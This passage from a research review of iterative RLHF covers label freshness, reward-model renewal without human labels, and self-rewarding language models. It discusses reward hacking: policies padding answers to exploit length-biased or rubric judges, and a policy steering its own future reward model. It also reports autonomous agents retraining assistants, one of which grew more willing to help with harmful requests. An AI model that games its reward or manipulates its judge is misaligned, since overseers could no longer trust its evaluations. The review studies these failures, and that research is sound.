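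The experiments varied what carried over from one round to the next. The reward model could train on only the latest labels ("take last"), on all labels so far ("concatenate"), or on a sample drawn from all rounds and no larger than a single batch. The policy could train against the latest reward model or a combination of all reward models so far. Each round's policy could start from the original fine-tuned model, the previous round's policy, or a point in between.

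In the first round, true reward collapsed to below its starting level once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, this no longer happened in the runs that restarted from the original model, whichever labels they used. The table compares these runs, which all used the latest reward model as the reward.

| Run | Labels used | Whose answers they compare | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
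| Round 1 | 1,000 | the original model's | negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 |
| Round 4, take last | 1,000 | the round 3 policy's | stays positive |
| Round 4, sample | 1,000 | those of the original model and all three later policies | stays positive, slightly higher than take last |
| Round 4, concatenate | 4,000 | those of the original model and all three later policies | highest, especially between 50 and 200 |

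The first two rows use the same number of labels, so the difference in their results comes from which model's answers the labels compare. Labels on a later policy's answers prevented the collapse, while labels on the original model's answers did not. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the freshness of labels matters apart from their number. However, the take-last result rests on four random seeds instead of eight.

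Keeping the old labels brought a further gain, most of which seems to come from having four times as many labels. A wider mixture of answers explains little of it, because the sampled set, which mixes labels from all four rounds, did only slightly better than take last. The experiment did not include a run with 4,000 labels on the original model's answers, so it is unclear whether a larger first batch would also have prevented the collapse. If so, a developer could have bought all the labels at the start.

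A larger first batch might have helped. Gao and colleagues used different models and data, but in their experiments 1,000 labels were too few to train a useful reward model. A developer with a better first reward model might gain less from the second batch. The simulated labels also lack the disagreement found among human annotators, which may make each batch look more useful than it would be in practice.

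Even in these favourable conditions, the gains from further rounds shrank after the third round in most settings, as the proxy reward came closer to the true one. Slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every setting. In each round, the gap between the two rewards widened again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

At the smaller size, old reward models were a poor substitute for old labels. Averaging the scores or weights of all reward models so far did about as well as using only the latest one. But with 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score came close to concatenating the labels.

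### Fresh labels after a collapse

Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, despite fresh labels before each round. Runs that sampled their labels in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every time.

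The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, a policy gives nearly the same answer each time, so reinforcement learning has few differences to reward. Even a better reward model can't reward a good answer that the policy no longer produces.

Starting from a point between the last round's initial and final weights worked better. These runs improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

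In this simulation, new labels helped a model that had begun to get worse only if the developer also went back to an earlier version of the model or had stopped before the damage was severe. The common claim suggests instead that the developer should collect new labels and carry on training. Going back to an earlier version discards whatever the policy learned in the rounds after it, so those rounds contribute only through the labels they produced.

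### A few hundred votes each

The experiments so far used between a thousand and more than a million comparisons. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents could do with a few hundred. Ten language models worked as agents, writing code and running training jobs without human help. In the first stage, each agent turned the same 30-billion-parameter pretrained model into a chat assistant. Visitors to a website then asked questions, read answers from two anonymous assistants and voted for the better one.

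The second stage ran from 10 to 13 October 2026. Each agent received the votes that involved its own assistant (213 to 276 per agent), along with the questions and both answers. It had 72 hours, 500 hours of GPU time and $150 for its own model calls to improve the assistant. Huang and colleagues told the agents how they had collected the votes, but not what patterns the votes contained.

The new assistants then competed in a second round of voting. The old ones did not take part, so the researchers compared the two rounds using NVIDIA's own chat version of the same pretrained model, which took part in both. After an adjustment for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants had moved closer to its rating. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into one the better assistant wins about 54% of the time.

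This effect is small, and the scale used to measure it is uncertain. All ten comparisons depend on the first-round rating of NVIDIA's model, which was 1,094 with a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. If the true value was 30 points lower, the median gain disappears. An error in that one rating could have shifted all ten results in the same direction, so "eight of ten" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The largest gains were also among the assistants with the lowest first-round ratings, which had the most room to improve and were the most likely to have been rated too low by chance in the first round.

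Besides the feedback, the agents received three more days and more computing time, and Huang and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. The agent MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained on its assistant's own answers to public prompts rather than on its votes, and still gained 68 points. Other agents trained on whichever answer people had preferred, which often came from a competing assistant, so some of their improvement may have come from imitating a better model.

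The clearest success came from fixing an obvious fault, answers that were too short. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced the lowest-rated assistant, whose median answer was only 61 tokens long. In the second stage the median rose to 508 tokens, and the assistant gained 172 points even after the adjustment for length. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, so longer answers don't explain every improvement.

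Some agents responded to people's taste in presentation as well as to real faults. One used a reward model to help choose prompts and saved versions of its assistant, though by the agent's own measurement the reward model agreed with the votes only about as well as answer length did. Another concluded that length was "the only lever" and trained its assistant to give longer answers. GPT-6 Astra, whose assistant was already level with NVIDIA's, instead read 170 of its 213 comparisons, wrote 76 corrected answers and trained on those. Its assistant's answers became shorter, and it stayed level under the adjusted rating. Under the unadjusted rating, it fell from 21 to 93 points behind NVIDIA's model.

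The votes had little effect on general ability. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's chat version each assistant closed on 12 benchmarks, and the median change was 2 percentage points. Gains in votes were unrelated to gains on the benchmarks. MiniMax's assistant lost 18 points on the benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the required format. Its score on a test of willingness to help with harmful requests also rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

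## Can a reward model be renewed without new human labels?

Fresh labels are valuable partly because they cover the policy's newer answers. Sampling those answers is easy, and people are needed only to judge them. Researchers have therefore tried to update a separate reward model without new human judgements, either by labelling new answers automatically or by using the old human labels differently.

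In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how often reward models disagree with people. They trained ten policies and ten reward models on different amounts of question-and-answer data from the website StackExchange, then ran reinforcement learning with each pairing. Beyond a certain quality, a better reward model or a better starting policy no longer improved the result. They then asked people to compare two of the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. The best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, while random guessing would disagree on 50%. Larger models did not help, as agreement was 60.5% with 7 billion parameters and 60.4% with 70 billion.

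Distribution shift explains only part of this mismatch. Reinforcement learning had not yet changed these policies, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model apparently ranked only about 66% of ordinary held-out pairs correctly. Some of the errors a renewal method has to fix are therefore present from the start.

Lu and colleagues found that training improved when they dropped the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed. They also automated the selection by having GPT-4 write deliberately worse answers to each prompt and checking whether the reward model overrated them, with more weight on answers the policy was likely to produce. Removing the worst fifth of prompts by this measure helped, while removing a random fifth did not. Filtering prompts avoids some of the reward model's errors during training but doesn't correct them.

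### Labelling the best and worst answers

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) turns a reward model's own scores into new training data. For each unlabelled prompt, the policy generates N answers. The existing preference model selects the best and the worst, and the pair goes into the training set as if a person had preferred the first. A new reward model then trains on both the old human labels and these pseudo-labels.

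Suppose N is 4 and the policy writes these answers to the ice prompt:

| Answer | Score from an accurate reward model | Score from one that prefers length |
|---|---|---|
| A: water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B: cold things rise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: one correct sentence, then three paragraphs of invented detail | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| D: "It is less dense." | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The accurate reward model correctly labels A as better than B. The other labels C as better than D, although D is true and most of C is invented. Retraining on that label raises C's score further above D's, so the new reward model rewards padding more strongly than the old one did. The procedure can't reveal the mistake because its only check on the labels is the model that produced them.

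Pace and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs about which the preference model was most confident, and this improved their results. Filtering by confidence removes close calls, where random errors matter most, but it keeps the high-confidence mistakes that a strong bias produces. It would make the labels worse in the ice example, where the correct label comes from a gap of 0.8 (a confidence of 0.69) and the wrong one from a gap of 2.3 (a confidence of 0.91). A confidence threshold of 0.8 would discard the correct label and keep the wrong one.

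Their theoretical guarantee has the same limit. If the model's estimate of how often people would prefer one answer to another is never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the new label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% for ε = 0.1. But the error must stay within ε for every possible pair, including pairs unlike any that people labelled. If people would prefer C to D only 20% of the time, the model that scores longer answers higher is off by 0.71. With ε that large, 1 − 2ε is negative, so the guarantee is uninformative.

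The method worked well in the experiments. Pace and colleagues trained the first preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset of Reddit summaries, then generated pseudo-labels with N = 64 for the prompts in the other half. The table shows how well the resulting 11-billion-parameter reward models agreed with held-out human labels. It also shows how often the summary each reward model chose as the best of 64 beat an ordinary summary from the same policy. A separate model trained on held-out human preferences judged these comparisons.

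| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus machine-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best answer against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best answer against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs did not help, because the two items in a pair are often close in quality. The best and worst of 64 are usually far enough apart that small errors don't reverse their order.

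Part of the gain probably came from the choice of teacher. The preference model that produced the pseudo-labels was already 72.5% accurate. It read both answers together, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one alone, but reinforcement learning needs a model that scores single answers. The new reward model may therefore have become more accurate mainly by learning to match its teacher, which had trained on the same human labels.

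The pseudo-labels helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, and sometimes more. Pace and colleagues point out that the human labels were for comparisons between summaries the policy had not necessarily written, while the pseudo-labels were for comparisons between its own. So the result shows that machine labels on relevant summaries can match human labels on less relevant ones. Pace and colleagues did not test human labels on the policy's own summaries.

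They also repeated the procedure, using each new reward model to label the next batch. Accuracy on the human labels fell, losing some of its earlier gain, while the quality of the chosen summaries kept rising. The reward model may have become better at judging its own policy's answers and worse at judging others. But the judge of summary quality had learned from the same dataset as the reward model, so the two could share some biases. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of overoptimisation up to N = 64, and gains were smaller where the first preference model was less accurate.

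### Making a few human labels go further

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) began with labels for only 15% of a dataset and let the reward model label the rest. For each pair of answers, the model estimates the probability that each answer is good. At first, the procedure keeps pairs in which one estimate is above 0.55 and the other is below 0.45. Once such pairs run short, it keeps pairs whose estimates differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. The model retrains on the selected pairs and labels the data again, and training stops when too few pairs qualify.

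Across four datasets and three language models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.88 percentage points over the starting reward model. The final accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of reward models trained on all the labels, and it was higher than theirs in five of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4, so not all of this comparison is with human judgement.

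The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. With Llama 3 8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.6%. On Stack Overflow questions, the starting model was already as accurate as the one trained on all the labels, at 69%, and it improved by 1.8 points. The first round of self-labelling raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points. The second round helped least and in one case lowered accuracy, so the researchers switched to harder pairs for the third.

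Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls from round to round if the reward model's confident labels remain right more often than not. This is the assumption most in doubt when a policy changes. Their experiments don't test it, because the reward model labelled answers already in the dataset, and they left a loop with newly generated answers to future work. The method may save most of the cost of a first batch of human labels but still leave a second batch necessary once the policy has changed.

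### Using the average answer as a reference

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the relabelling during the reinforcement learning run. Its method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, a value function that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. At each step, the policy writes a group of answers. SAVE labels answers that score above the predicted average as good and those below it as bad, and discards those close to it. It then trains the reward model to move the good answers' scores further above the average and the bad answers' scores further below it. The updated reward model scores the group again, and SAVE uses the new scores to update the policy.

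The average adapts to each prompt, but it comes from the reward model's own scores. In the column of the table above that favors length, the average is about 0.83, so C and A count as good and B and D as bad. A strict threshold would leave only C and D.

Wang and colleagues started from a strong reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 76.7% with answers from one policy, and to 77.3% with answers from a stronger one. Further training on an existing preference dataset, without new answers, raised it to 76.4%, so the policies' answers added 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

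They also tried pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of each group, much as West-of-N does, and accuracy stayed at 76.0–76.1%. They say this is because the rule forces the scores apart even when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the reward model learns superficial differences. The result may also differ from West-of-N's earlier success because Pace and colleagues had a more accurate teacher and mixed in human labels at every round, while the newer experiment used a reward model already trained on a large preference dataset.

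The small gain in accuracy came with a larger gain in the policy's performance. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with answers judged by a language model, the stronger policy won 31.9% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. Training with the frozen reward model reduced this to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%. A fresh policy trained with the finished reward model reached 33.9%. This is direct but modest evidence that updating a reward model without new labels can turn a decline into a gain. Wang and colleagues tested only policies of 3 to 4 billion parameters and used no human judges.

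### Treating the newer answer as better

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) renew the reward model with labels based on the order of training. They first improve the policy with the current reward model. For a new set of prompts, they then sample one answer from the policy before this update and one from the policy after it, and label the newer answer as better. They train the reward model on these pairs, then train the policy again with the new reward model.

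The label is right only if the update improved the policy. If the policy instead learned to write a worse answer, C, where it used to write A, the procedure still adds the label "C is better than A". To guard against this, Shi and colleagues keep the version of the policy that most often beats its predecessor, and stop if no version wins at least 60% of comparisons. They also discard pairs in which the newer answer scores much worse than the older one. Both checks use the old reward model, so neither can detect an overoptimised policy that still scores well.

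Another safeguard relies on the outside knowledge that reward models tend to favour long answers. When selecting answers to train the policy, the researchers use the shortest answer with an above-average score as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. With the length-biased scores in the ice example, C and A are above average and A is shorter, so the rule correctly ranks A above D. Designing such a rule requires knowing about the bias in advance, so this approach can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

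Mutual-Taught raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts for which GPT-4 judges the responses. Repeated DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used all the prompts to train the policy, while Mutual-Taught reserved a third of them for the reward model. When Shi and colleagues updated the reward model only on pairs it had labelled itself, without the pairs that compare old and new policies, the policy's win rate was 6.3 points lower, about the same as with the frozen reward model. Comparing old and new policies seems to have added something that self-labelling did not.

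The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points. The starting policy was already stronger on reasoning questions, and its updates there were probably real improvements more often. Another language model, Mistral 7B, scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the new reward model, compared with 42.0% with the original.

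A second round brought further gains, but Shi and colleagues restarted both models from their original versions and used the trained versions only to produce data. They warn that overoptimisation may still occur if the rounds continue without limit.

### Reweighting the old labels

A developer can also avoid machine labels altogether and change how much each human label counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original labels, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

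(current probability of the first answer × current probability of the second) / (starting probability of the first × starting probability of the second).

Suppose the starting policy gave A 40% of the time, B just under 60%, and C once in 100,000 answers. The current policy gives A 60%, B 10% and C 30%. A pair of A and B has a weight of 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.25, and a pair of A and C has 1.5 × 30,000 = 45,000. With unlimited labels, these weights would make the old dataset equivalent to one drawn from the current policy.

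Now suppose people labelled 10,000 pairs from the starting policy. The chance that C appears among them is about 18%. If it doesn't, the reward model can't learn what people think of C, whatever weights are chosen. If it appears once, that single judgement outweighs all the others combined, so one careless labeller could determine what the reward model learns.

Language models give every possible answer some probability, so in theory the weights are always defined. In practice, the starting policy must have produced answers like the new ones often enough for people to have judged several. Ackermann and colleagues derive a bound on the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as many labels.

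The method avoids extreme weights by raising each one to the power 0.001, which turns 45,000 into about 1.01, so the retrained reward model treats the old labels almost equally. Yet the full method did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored 73.6% of its summaries above the reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the shares were 79.8% and 64.9%.

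Most of this improvement seems to have come from moving the starting point of the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues reset to the latest policy whenever they retrained the reward model. This let the policy change more. In a separate test, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the starting point alone won 67.5%, and the two-stage version of the full method won 68.6%. A third stage raised that to 71.7%. These are single runs, and the baseline's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the 1.1-point gain from retraining the reward model could be chance.

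The same experiments included a version of an earlier method that samples answers from the current policy and adds machine-generated labels. It did worse than the frozen reward model in three of the four settings where both were tested, so such labels can't be assumed to help.

### Can the policy steer its own judge?

Every method that trains a reward model on the policy's answers gives the policy some influence over its future scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can cause a failure they call "alignment collapse", even when the labels are correct. The answers that one reward model overrates come to dominate the training data for the next, which can end up with the same errors or worse ones.

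They describe the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the data the policy has produced. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

score of the answer + effect of training on that answer on the policy's average score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning includes only the first term, because it treats the reward model as fixed during each update. Gauthier and colleagues call the second one the parameter-steering term. Despite its name, including it can improve the policy's behavior. If true labels will soon correct the score of an overrated answer, producing that answer is a poor way to earn reward after the next update.

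Their proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of this term to the score. In the simplest case it is

−γ × (score − true quality) × s,

where γ sets the strength of the correction and s measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the reward model's weights. Suppose C scores 2.0 but has a true quality of 0.6, while A scores 1.2 and deserves it. With γ and s both equal to 1, C's corrected score is 0.6 and A's stays at 1.2, so the policy now moves towards A.

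The true quality of an answer is usually unknown, so a second version estimates the reward model's error from how scores change between successive reward models. If retraining lowers the score of answers like C, the earlier reward model was probably overrating them, and the policy gets a penalty for producing more of them.

In a small simulation with a known optimum, the ordinary policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model helped considerably. A strong reward model may therefore avoid much of the problem without correction.

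Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using a second, frozen Llama model of the same size in place of human judges. A larger language model then compared answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the version that could consult the stand-in judge when choosing answers beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons. The version that estimated the error won 54.6%, with ties on nearly half the questions. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary run got worse over time.

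The stand-in judge labelled the reward model's training data in every run, so even the second version needed a steady supply of outside judgements. Without them, the correction could backfire. If a reward model that favours length is retrained on its own label that C is better than D, C's score is likely to rise. C would then be estimated as underrated, and the policy would get a bonus for writing it.

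## Can a model act as its own judge?

The methods in the last section updated a separate reward model. A simpler design uses one network as both policy and judge. The network writes several answers to a prompt, grades them in response to a second prompt, and trains on the grades. The judge changes whenever the policy does, so there is no frozen reward model to become outdated. But the grades come from the same weights as the answers, so the design can only work if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

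### When is judging easier than answering?

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between the two, and point out that researchers often discuss them as if they were one. The first is computational: a completed sudoku is easier to check than to fill in. The second is factual. A fact can be easier to recognise than to recall, and a yes-or-no verdict takes one token, while an answer takes many, any of which can go wrong. The third is aesthetic, as when people recognise great prose that they could never write.

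*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) gives a definition that covers all of them. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that a model f gives. A judge gives each answer y to a prompt x a score v(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution,

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(v(x, y)),

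and the generation–verification gap is

J(f_w) − J(f).

This is how much the judge's filtering raises average quality, before any training. When a model judges itself, f also produces the scores.

Suppose the policy again answers the ice prompt correctly (A) 40% of the time and wrongly (B) 60% of the time, and then judges its own answers. If it accepts A in 80% of cases and B in 30%, then 64% of the accepted answers are A, and the gap is 0.24. If it accepts both in 80% of cases, the gap is zero. If B sounds so confident that the judge accepts it 90% of the time, while still accepting A 80% of the time, the share of A falls to 37% and the gap is slightly negative. The gap therefore depends on whether the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and a high accuracy figure doesn't establish that.

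In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models write sentences containing given words, then asked each model whether its sentences had used the words correctly. People accepted 27%, 39% and 60% of the sentences, and the models' verdicts were right 42%, 54% and 66% of the time. Pang and colleagues concluded that judging is easier than writing. But when only 27% of sentences are good, a judge that always says no is right 73% of the time. Only the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, judged more accurately than it would have by always giving the same answer. The training results are better evidence that a model can usefully judge itself. Using a model's own verdicts as the reward raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 31.2% to 37.1%.

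*Mind the Gap* found a gap in larger models on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, but only in the largest models on sudoku. It found none on trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer, such as who won a tournament, can't tell whether a proposed answer is right.

The trivia result may not hold for facts that a model has only partly learned. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on 150 invented facts and tested them after every pass through the data, giving equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed once they had seen the facts often enough. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers sooner than the ability to recognise them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real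 data such as basketball scores. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model may be worse at rejecting its own wrong guesses, because it already rates them as plausible.

*Mind the Gap* found that the gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds of judging, filtering and retraining. A LessWrong commenter had given the same number of rounds a year earlier without citing an experiment. The ice example suggests one reason. Training on the accepted answers raises A's share to 64%, and if the acceptance rates stay the same, two more rounds raise it to 83% and then 93%. If the judge accepts the wrong answer more often, the same process makes the wrong answer dominant. In both cases filtering eventually changes nothing, so a gap of zero doesn't mean the answers are right.

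### Three rounds with Llama 2

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the first strong case for a reward model that improves along with the policy. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3,200 questions and answers from Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. To teach the model to judge, they took other questions for which people had ranked several answers. A model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and they kept its output only if the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had, which left 1,630 examples of judging.

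Under the judging prompt, the model gives an answer up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and reflecting expert knowledge. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the score.

In each round, a fixed chat version of Llama 2 wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless their scores were equal. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the new model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

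| Model | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The human-based examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Second | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Third | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 decided the win rates, but a small human test gave a similar result. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the third model's answers in 66% of cases and those of a model trained only on the 3,200 human examples in 18%. The third model's answers were also 2.3 times as long as the first model's, which may explain part of its success. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-judged rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

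The judge improved without new human labels, but most of its skill came from the old ones. Before training on the judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on them raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added another 3.0. Earlier human feedback also entered through other models. The model that wrote the prompts had gone through Meta's RLHF, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, another company's model, to help decide when to stop training. They ran only three rounds and expected the gains to level off.

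### Why the gains level off

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the model directly on answering but only indirectly on judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third job, comparing two of the model's own judgements of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model wrote seven answers to each prompt, judged each answer 11 times, and then trained on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements. Over four rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the third job reached 35.5%.

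The judge became less discriminating. When the model compared two judgements that gave different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. The average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its gains in agreement with human rankings did not last. The policy still improved in the third and fourth rounds, so an overgenerous judge can be useful for a while, as long as it ranks answers well enough.

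*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect unreliable judgements instead. Models of about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when asked for a score, so the method uses the score that DPO computes from the policy's own probabilities. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five answers to every prompt, and the method averages how often the two rankings agree across all prompts. If they agree on an average of eight of the ten possible pairs, it puts a weight of 0.8 on the current model's preference and 0.2 on the opposite one.

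Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. For the stronger Llama 3, plain self-rewarding raised the average from 80.2% to 80.7%, and CREAM raised it to 83.4%. CREAM's check for agreement between successive versions works well against judgements that flip at random between rounds, but it can't detect a stable bias, such as a preference for long answers, because versions that share the bias will agree.

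Even when a judge ranks answers correctly, the answers it pairs can become too similar to be useful for training. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round of self-rewarding. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold because the model's worst answers improved along with its best. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so when the two are nearly alike, the changes largely cancel. Razin and colleagues found the same problem in reward models whose scores are too close together.

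The proposed remedy takes rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 29.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after two rounds, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which took about as much computing. Using only the old rejected answers for four rounds gave 29.1%, so they account for nearly all of the gain. With 70 billion parameters, the advantage was much smaller, at 33.7% against 32.9%. Old answers keep the contrast between chosen and rejected answers large, but they may mostly teach the model to avoid faults it no longer has.

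### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives an answer, not a grade the model assigns after reading it, so the most likely answer always gets the highest reward.

They assume that the ideal result of each update is among the models that training can reach. They also assume that every model in the sequence gives its favourite answer to any prompt a probability of at least c, and that the favourite leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability. After T rounds with n pairs each, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

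(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

where κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite answer. A hesitant starting model has a large κ₀, but that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this as the explanation of why repetition works.

The bound concerns only how confident the model becomes. In the ice example, the model starts by giving the wrong answer, B, a probability of 60%. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so B rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The guarantee still holds, even though the model becomes almost certain that cold things rise. This process, called sharpening, improves accuracy when a model's most common answers are mostly right and lowers it when they are mostly wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the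 early rounds don't optimize for any external preference.

Extra rounds also shrink the bound less than the exponential suggests, by half at most. Because c covers the starting model too, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. The bound is also very loose for long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Even with γ and δ close to 1, n would have to exceed roughly 38,000 before the bound excluded anything.

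### Written principles and rubrics

Many requests have no single correct answer, so a judge needs some statement of what makes an answer good. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model decides which of two answers follows them better. These decisions are used to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. In the original version, the principles replaced human labels about harm, but people still provided the labels about helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues cite a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback. But the reward model in constitutional AI is separate from the policy and stays fixed while the policy trains, so it can fall behind, just as one trained on human labels can.

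A rubric is more specific than a principle. It lists criteria for a prompt or type of prompt and assigns points to each. People, or a model following their instructions, choose the criteria and their point values. A rubric for the ice prompt might give one point for mentioning density and another for explaining that water expands as it freezes. The judge can apply these criteria to millions of answers without further human work, but it can't reward a quality that nobody thought to include.

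The five-point prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is itself a rubric, and small changes to it had a large effect. When Yuan and colleagues presented the scale as a choice between levels of quality instead of points to add up, a model's agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. None of the five criteria is directly about whether an answer is true. Answer C is mostly invented, but it is relevant, covers the question and could easily pass for expert knowledge.

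Policies can learn to exploit such omissions during training. In *Rubric Dropout* and in the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, policies learned to get high scores from frozen judges with formulaic answers. A judge that trains along with the policy can also fail by becoming more lenient, as the one in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did. Yang, Fu and colleagues expect exploitation and correlated errors to become more likely as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

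### Does the judge share the model's blind spots?

The main objection to self-judging is that a model will approve its own mistakes, because the same missing knowledge or faulty reasoning produces both the answer and the judgement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues report studies in which models favoured their own outputs when revising them, and others in which answers got worse after models tried to correct them without outside feedback.

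The cleanest test comes from Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out from their statements who lies. A model wrote solutions to puzzles with two or three people and judged each solution several times. The researchers discarded solutions with divided verdicts and trained the model on the rest with DPO. In comparison runs, they replaced the model's verdicts with the correct ones. The table shows the accuracy of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on puzzles with two to eight people.

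| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round with correct verdicts | 46.6% |
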